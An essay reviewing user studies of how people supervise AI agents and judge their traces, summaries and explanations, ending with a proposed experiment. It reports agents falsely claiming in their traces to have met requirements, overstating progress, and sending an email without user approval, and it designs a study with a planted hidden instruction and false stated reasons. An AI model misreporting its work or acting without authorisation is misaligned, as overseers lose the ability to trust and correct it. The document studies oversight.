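Researchers have watched people in the hypothetical office manager's position decide whether to accept an agent's work. In the most detailed research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

### Errors people missed in an ordinary trace

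In the first study, participants had used agents before but not Magentic-UI, and they ran three tasks at once. The trace showed the agent's plan, actions and screenshots (Level 1 of the SAT model) and its reasons for each action (part of Level 2), but no forecasts.

Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, but 16 of the 31 attempts they completed ended in a wrong result. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to a cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna appetizer recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to price annual passes to an aquarium.

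In the aquarium task, the agent had to calculate how much a family of four would save over four visits. For six participants, it couldn't find the child price and estimated it instead. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants discovered this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

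These mistakes resemble the subscription agent's 90-day criterion. In each case, the request left a detail unspecified, and the agent filled it in without making the choice obvious. People also noticed some problems but accepted them. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, "which kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

But it isn't always clear what counts as a mistake. Aquarium prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. In the vehicle experiments, by contrast, the experimenters decided in advance which plan was right.

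### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the summaries to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They could also say that there wasn't enough information to tell.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, which is Level 1 information.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. It covered Level 1 and some of Level 2.
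- The specification was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests. This is mostly Level 2 information.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
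| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification looks best, but each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so the flowchart may just have had harder tasks. The percentages for wrong answers also correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23, so only three judgments separate each summary from the next.

The full trace was always available beside the summary. Participants consulted it eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Some of the specification's advantage might therefore come from the extra checking it prompted, which would also help explain the extra time.

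### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

But an agent can choose a good method and carry it out badly. In the recipe task, the agent went to the right website, but in most of the failed attempts it didn't scroll down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was on the screen. A flowchart of such an attempt might list the steps as "open the website, find appetizers with tuna, save the list". Someone could read it carefully, confirm that the method is sound, and still not know that the agent missed the examples.

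Looking at the process did help when a whole step was missing. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child, which the task required. A summary of the process can therefore reveal a bad method, but it tends to hide mistakes in carrying out the steps. For example, the office manager would probably approve of a flowchart that said "look up sign-ins, pick out unused accounts, cancel them", even if the agent had made a mistake in one of those steps.

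The mere presence of evidence could also be persuasive. One person accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have relied on themselves. Several people didn't open all the screenshots that supported a claim.

Removing the process isn't a good solution, because participants found the specification hard to follow without it. One said its context was "very torn apart". But another preferred the specification because it was the only summary that showed what the agent had failed to find. This participant felt the other two summaries conveyed more confidence than the result justified.

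### Quicker checking and misplaced confidence

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if something contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if it was unclear. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. The display still covered only Levels 1 and 2.

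Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, an effect size corrected for small samples. People correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but overall accuracy hardly changed, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85).

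The published averages are precise enough to work out how many answers of each kind people accepted and rejected.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

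Accuracy rose with the new interface only because people accepted two more correct answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as with the standard trace. The same pattern appeared in the Western Australian vehicle experiments, where fuller displays mostly increased hits and left correct rejections unchanged.

I would worry more about the last two rows than about the flat accuracy.

With the standard trace, people who wrongly accepted an answer were noticeably less sure than people who rightly accepted one, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

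Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be responsible. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent falsely claimed in its trace to have met it. One participant said that the tick made the system seem "100% confident". In Mercado's experiment with vehicles, by contrast, everything the agent displayed was accurate.

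Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so people may normally catch a smaller share of wrong answers than the 13 out of 24 caught in the study.

The gain in speed is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

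### Plans that look right

People might catch more mistakes if they could work on the plan instead of just reading it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action during the run. The display covered Level 1. It showed a detailed plan and, for those who supervised the run, each proposed action. The experiment varied people's control over the agent more than what they saw.

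Three of the six initial plans had flaws. In a currency task, for instance, the user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. As a tutorial had explained, the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it would skip one of the exchanges.

He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a lower-quality one. Between 75% and 97% of participants met this standard on tasks that began with good plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% did on tasks that began with flawed plans. The average was about 50% in all four groups, roughly what someone would score by trusting every plan.

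Editing plans didn't help people calibrate their trust, although 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan. Editing raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also made some good plans worse. When the agent ran without supervision, its success rate at setting an alarm fell from 95% with the original plan to 75% with edited ones. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which was reasonable for half the tasks.

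The low calibration scores show that people missed flaws in the plans, which isn't quite the same as misjudging what would happen, because a flawed plan could still work. The credit-card plan counted as flawed, yet the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time when it ran unaided. The plan for a trip to Japan counted as good, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded only 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would have been marked as miscalibrated on both, despite being right about the most likely outcomes.

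The trip task also provides the best evidence for supervising the run, because approving each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, although most people still let the wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, neither form of involvement reliably improved the results. Both increased workload on NASA-TLX scales and made people less confident. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than current ones, so its error rates are out of date, but people may still have difficulty spotting a flaw in a tidy plan.

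### Does visible reasoning earn too much trust?

A supervisor who can't check an answer has to judge it by the explanation. To recreate this situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to very hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation, or none. All the explanations were Level 2 information.

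The table gives the share of answers that people accepted, with sensitivity and bias calculated from those shares.

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
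| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning increased their acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. By this calculation, the full reasoning improved sensitivity as much as two-sided arguments did. The paper concludes that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. The figures don't support the first claim, which better describes the one-sided argument, since people who read it accepted more answers of both kinds.

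Arguments on both sides produced the fewest wrong acceptances, which matters if a wrong answer could do serious harm. But each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Feeling that one has followed a model's reasoning is apparently a poor reason to believe its answer. Half of all the answers in the experiment were wrong. When people said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

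Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the quality of the reasoning more directly by adding flaws to it. Each of 800 people saw one image with a description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
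|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

People trusted reasoning less when it contained contradictions or made-up claims. They were much worse at noticing that something was missing, and Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models. Everything in the subscription agent's explanation could be true and consistent, but the agent still made an omission by failing to check whether anything else depended on the survey tool.

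Trust also correlated strongly (0.82) with whether people agreed with the verdict. That may be partly because these were moral questions, where readers already have opinions and nobody can look up the answer. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but didn't change their trust ratings, so its effect wouldn't have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

### What prompts people to look closely

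A visible failure gets people's attention far better than an explanation does. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail. The experiment varied the agent's work, not the SAT levels of the display.

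Participants easily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Dissanayake and colleagues heard much the same in earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless something had gone wrong. Another became more careful after finding that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. The office manager would notice a failure if the website stopped producing enquiries, but only after the cancellation.

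People also become wary when an agent does something they can't take back. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send email. Its chat window showed the agent's actions and reasoning, which covered parts of Levels 1 and 2. In one of the five tasks, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first.

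Students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 out of 5 for the email task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. Their wish to approve its actions in advance averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. Even a student who had told the agent to send the email thought it should have stopped for a review. Students were much more relaxed about a task with higher stakes, in which the agent identified the right version of an assignment to submit, because they could check its choice before acting on it.

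Pochampally and colleagues attribute the discomfort to the agent acting without authorisation rather than to bad work. This probably explains most of it, but the email task also had the lowest success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some students may have disliked the email itself. The missing information was at Level 1. The students needed to see the proposed action while they could still stop it, and 15 of the 20 asked for better previews.

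### Workload and finding information

None of these studies measured situation awareness with a standard method such as SAGAT or SART. The *AgentGUI* test came closest, because its questions had right and wrong answers. The eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, one with the new interface and one with the dashboard. The questions covered what the agent had done, how long each part took, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, covering Level 1 and the agent's written reasoning.

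Besides answering faster, people got more answers right with the new interface, 93% compared with 80% for the dashboard. One person scored 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. On questions adapted from the NASA-TLX, participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the new interface. But the accuracy test was open-book and included hints about where to look, so it mostly measured perception. A supervisor usually has to work out what to look for without being given the question.

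In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured workload with the full NASA-TLX. Fourteen participants, all researchers, each reviewed two finished agent runs on their own research questions. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and each produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants reviewed one run with a chat window and a document viewer. For the other, they also had Atlas's tree of the agent's decisions, which provided Level 1 and Level 2 information by showing the options the agent had ruled out or postponed and its reasons.

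The median workload score was 12.0 out of 20 without the tree and 8.8 with it. Ratings of how well people understood what the agent had decided, and why, rose from 3.8 to 6.0 out of 7. The rejected options appeared in the full transcript, which was available both times, so the improvement came from how Atlas arranged the information.

Suh and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood a run correctly. Their participants felt better informed, but the people who grew more confident in wrong answers with the new Magentic-UI interface also felt better informed. Some participants also found Atlas no better than the ordinary workspace for judging whether findings contradicted each other or answered the research question.

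### Compared with the vehicle experiments

In the vehicle experiments, fuller displays mostly left workload ratings unchanged, perhaps because they added a few icons or a line of text to a tidy screen. By contrast, a language-model agent's trace is long and messy, so a better display can reduce workload by giving people less to read. Giving people more to do, as He and colleagues did, increases workload.

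In both fields, people tend to accept more good work without catching more bad work, possibly for the same reason. A display built from the agent's own account makes correct work easy to confirm, but when the agent is wrong, the account often repeats the error as fact. That would explain the green ticks. It would also explain why the more promising results for catching errors came from displays that pointed to possible weaknesses, such as the line about fog in Mercado's experiment or arguments against an answer. It wouldn't explain the Recommender's bar charts, which contained enough information to expose the mistake.

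People in the Western Australian vehicle experiments also had far more practice than participants in the final Magentic-UI study. They often completed 100 or more missions with immediate feedback, while the Magentic-UI participants judged four runs with each interface. Someone who used the specification every day might learn to distrust its ticks, or might stop reading anything else.

Small studies like these are good for finding kinds of failure, but they can't reliably measure a modest improvement. With twelve participants, researchers can discover that users accept a wrong answer because the process looks sensible, and hear them explain why. But participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, which is compatible with a true gain or loss of up to about 28 percentage points, even if we treat every judgment as independent. A good chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 65%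 would require about 300 judgments of wrong answers with each interface. By comparison, in the vehicle experiment on confidence labels, 131 students judged nearly 3,300 wrong recommendations with each display.

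## How much should an agent show, and when?

Designers have to choose a display before anyone has run studies of that size. They can show the whole trace, show everyone the same selection, let users ask for more, or have software adjust the level of detail.

If an agent shows everything, people may not find the crucial fact. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in long reasoning traces felt overloaded and asked for shorter versions that highlighted assumptions and turning points. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems. All eight found it mentally taxing to work out from the logs what the agents had done, and three took notes to reorganise the information. Pu and colleagues cite work by Fernandes and colleagues, who found that wordy reasoning traces can make people perform worse and misjudge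 how well they did.

A fixed selection is shorter and also reaches users who don't suspect a problem, but people disagree about what belongs in it. One participant in *When the Chain Breaks* first asked whether the plan was reasonable, another looked at the key assumptions, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. A designer in Pu and colleagues' study wanted to know where the agent got its font and spacing, and had no use for notes about an algorithm, even though the notes identified real gaps.

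### Letting people choose

The experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested whether people use an explanation better when they have asked for it. The reasoning was that someone who requests information probably values it, and so will read it more carefully.

Students did the Western Australian vehicle task with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Each completed 50 missions with the sparse display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 in which they could choose between them. In the first experiment, 73 students studied each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and picked a display before any advice appeared. In the second, 88 students started each of the 50 choice missions with the sparse display and could switch to the fuller one at any time.

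Students chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay and added little clutter. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it.

Having the choice didn't help students reject more bad advice or improve their sensitivity in either experiment. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the correct recommendations when they could choose, compared with 92% when they always had the fuller display and 88% when they never did. They rated their workload higher with choice in the first experiment, but not in the second.

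The first experiment was a weak test of choice because the fuller display itself did not improve sensitivity. But choice also added nothing in the second experiment, where the fuller display came closer to producing its usual benefit.

One likely reason is that people asked for more information when the mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated missions where they chose the fuller display 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, and the others 3.9. Raising the stakes made no significant difference. But an agent can still get a task wrong when the task looks easy, as with the office manager's survey tool.

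Letting people choose what information to see may save time, though. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites an earlier vehicle experiment in which some people requested information as they needed it and others had to step through all of it. Those who could choose decided faster and were about as accurate as the others.

### Letting the software adjust

In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested an in-car voice assistant with 45 people who were doing another task at the same time. One version announced its planned steps and reported results as it went, and the other stayed silent until it had the final answer. The updates made the assistant seem faster, raised trust and lowered task load. In interviews, participants said they wanted a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable, and that the amount should also depend on the stakes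 and the situation.

Following that preference could make the out-of-the-loop problem worse, because a display that fades as people relax would remove the information that might alert them to a rare failure. A safer version would cut routine updates but keep warnings. The experiment can't settle this because it compared updates with silence, not an adaptive display with a fixed one.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, an adaptive panel beside the agent's chat that lists choices the agent made without being told to and ideas the user might explore. It shows more as the wait gets longer and as the agent produces more work. It also adjusts the mix of choices and ideas based on a language model's guess about whether the user is exploring or checking.

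Sixteen people each did one task with the Sidecar panel and one without it. With the panel, they spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it, and six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some suggestions were too far ahead of what they were thinking about, and one participant described getting caught in a loop of thinking ahead about thinking ahead.

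These results support having such a panel, but they don't show that its adaptation helped, since nobody used a version with a fixed amount of detail. Pu and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from behaviour, since someone who ignores the panel during one busy wait hasn't asked to see less in future. They suggest that the software propose a change and let the user accept or decline it.

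### Reasons while planning, status while working

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* offers a way to decide what to show at each stage. It crosses its three transparency levels with three degrees of task detail. Operational information is about the immediate action, tactical information covers the next few steps, and strategic information covers the overall goal. For an agent that pays a firm's expense claims, the nine combinations might look like this:

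| | Operational | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: current state** | Claim 14 is open | 13 of 40 claims checked | $3,000 left in the budget |
| **Level 2: reasoning** | The meal is under the $100 limit | Meals come first because their rules are simpler | The aim is to pay only what policy allows |
| **Level 3: intentions and predictions** | The agent will pay $86 | Travel claims come next | The month should end $400 under budget |

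A third dimension is the sense through which a person receives the message, such as sight, hearing or touch. A delivery drone that beeps as it descends gives Level 1 operational information by sound. A car that projects two possible routes onto the road, with their times and costs, gives Level 3 strategic information visually.

The paper's main advice on timing is to give reasons and forecasts during planning or when uncertainty is high, and brief status reports during execution. A person comparing plans has time to read and can still easily change the outcome, while long explanations during fast work may get in the way. The paper also recommends explaining unfamiliar tasks more and saving forecasts for quiet moments.

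This advice is sensible, but no user test supports it. The paper mentions pilot deployments but gives no results. The advice also assumes that planning ends before execution starts, whereas language-model agents keep revising their plans. If an agent decides halfway through to pay claims from a different account, a brief status line would hide the change that most needs explaining. A display could handle this by treating any major revision as a return to planning.

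Someone also has to decide when the agent should stop and ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that seven of eight people disliked checking an agent's work only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

Suppose a task has 30 steps and the agent has a 3% chance of making a mistake at each one. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. If the mistake comes at step 3 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo the 27 steps that followed. Checking every ten steps would reduce that to seven, but would interrupt the user two more times.

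Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time spent confirming, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks cut completion time by about 14% compared with one check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. A check saves time only if the person notices the mistake, so its value depends on what the display shows during the check.

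### Reviewing a run afterwards

People who were away during a run have to catch up later. Sheng and colleagues' system, DiLLS, organises the record of a multi-agent run into three layers. The top layer shows each plan, which of its actions failed and why the agents changed course. Opening an action shows its operations, and opening an operation shows the original log.

Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed runs, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log, with 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. They were also more confident with DiLLS (4.50 out of 5, against 3.42) and reported less workload. DiLLS helped most with poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot when reading a log one entry at a time.

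But Sheng and colleagues had no definitive list of failures, so some of the extra failures developers reported may not have been real. Developers did agree more when they used DiLLS. When three people examined the same run with it, 58% of the failures that any of them reported were reported by all three, compared with 20% using the log. They may have been more accurate, or the same warning icons may have led them to the same conclusions.

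DiLLS also gets some of its summaries by prompting the agents to assess their own progress, so those summaries can repeat the agents' mistakes. One developer noticed that the agents claimed progress although they had got no further than under the previous plan, and she found out why by opening the details. This is a good argument for layers, because they let a user check a summary against the record beneath it.

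Trace2Flow, the system in *From Review to Reuse*, turns a finished run into a graph. Each box is a step with its inputs and outputs, and the lines show how data moved between steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs in a total of 46 sessions. In half the sessions they had only the agent's chat window, with the request, the progress list and the output, and in the other half they also had the graph.

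The graph raised correct verdicts on whether the agent had done the job from 7 of 23 sessions to 15 of 23. People also answered more questions about the process correctly (82% against 57%). The benefit depended on the mistake:

| Mistake in the run | Correct verdicts, chat only | Correct verdicts, with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles sent to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List of non-fiction books never saved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
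| Old customer reviews added again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Fictional town accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

A missing list shows up as a missing branch, but a fictional town looks like any other piece of data. People were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the request and the output, but in only 1 of the 10 in which they looked at the output alone. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, however, so the comparison may not explain the whole difference.

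Every run in the study contained a mistake, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The graph may have improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious. Still, the result is more encouraging than that of Magentic-UI's checklist, which didn't help people reject more wrong answers, possibly because Trace2Flow builds its graph from the tools the agent actually used, while the checklist relied on the agent's account.

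Review after the run suits a draft report or a spreadsheet, but a payment needs a check beforehand.

### An experiment on the three levels

None of these studies varied the SAT levels separately. An experiment with the expense-claims agent could do so by replaying recorded runs, which *From Review to Reuse* showed is practical.

Participants would answer routine emails while the agent worked. The agent would pause before each payment for them to approve or reject it. They could open the receipts and the firm's policy at any time. Each person would judge 50 payments, ten of them wrong. Four of the 40 correct payments would contain a harmless slip, as in the vehicle experiments, so that spotting an error would not be enough reason to reject a payment.

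The experimenters would plant a mistake with a known cause by giving the agent a hidden instruction, such as to skip the duplicate check for staff whose earlier claims were all valid. They would use the run only if the agent paid the duplicate claim when given the instruction and refused it otherwise.

Every display would name the payment awaiting approval. Beyond that, the experimenters would switch three panels on or off independently, which gives eight displays:

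- The Level 1 panel lists the agent's goal, its plan and the checks it has completed. The duplicate check is missing from the list.
- The Level 2 panel gives the agent's reason: "Skipped the duplicate check because Dana's earlier claims were valid."
- The Level 3 panel gives the forecast: "Dana will have received $172 for meals on May 3. The payment can't be recalled after 5 p.m."

Each panel contains a clue to the same mistake, so no level does better just because it has the only clue. When a panel is off, an equally long list of irrelevant details about the claim would replace it, to keep the amount of information constant.

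A ninth group would see all three panels, but with plausible but false reasons for the ten wrong payments. For Dana's duplicate, the stated reason would be "The receipt matches and the meal is under the $100 limit." Those facts are true but don't explain why the agent missed the duplicate.

At unpredictable moments, the screen would go blank and the participant would answer questions like these:

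| What the question tests | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| What the agent has done | Which of these five claims has it paid? Which checks did it run on the last one? |
| Why | What led it to approve Dana's claim? Why did it put the hotel claim aside? |
| What it will do next | Which claim comes next? Which payments will it be too late to cancel in ten minutes? |

The experimenters would score the "why" answers against the known cause, not the text on the screen, so someone who believed a false reason would get the answer wrong however well they remembered it. Because the questions might prompt people to pay closer attention, a random half of each group would work without interruptions.

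The experimenters would record hits, correct rejections, decision time and NASA-TLX workload ratings. They would also count the emails answered, because the ratings can fail to show when other work suffers.

With 40 people per display, 160 would see any given panel and 160 would not. Each group of 160 would make 1,600 judgments of wrong payments. Judgments by the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 1,600 judgments would provide as much information as about 570 independent ones, which is still enough to detect a rise in correct rejections from 54% to 65%. The comparisons involving false reasons use single displays, so the groups seeing those displays would need about 90 people each.

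If the SAT model is right, each panel should mainly improve answers to its own kind of question, and better answers should come with better decisions. The clearest result against the model would be a rise in awareness without any rise in sensitivity. Suppose the Level 2 panel raised correct "why" answers from 50% to 75%, but people accepted and rejected the same payments as without it. If the other two panels also improved answers without improving decisions, the model would have failed as a guide to what supervisors need. The model would fail in a different way if all three panels improved every kind of answer equally, because the division into levels would then not predict which answers each panel improves.

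A rise in hits alone would count only partly in the model's favour, because the firm would still pay just as many duplicates.

Because the original transparency model assumes that the display is accurate, the false reasons test only whether the model transfers to language models. If people shown false reasons approved more wrong payments than people shown only Levels 1 and 3, adding reasons would be worse than leaving them out whenever those reasons misrepresent how the agent reached its decision.
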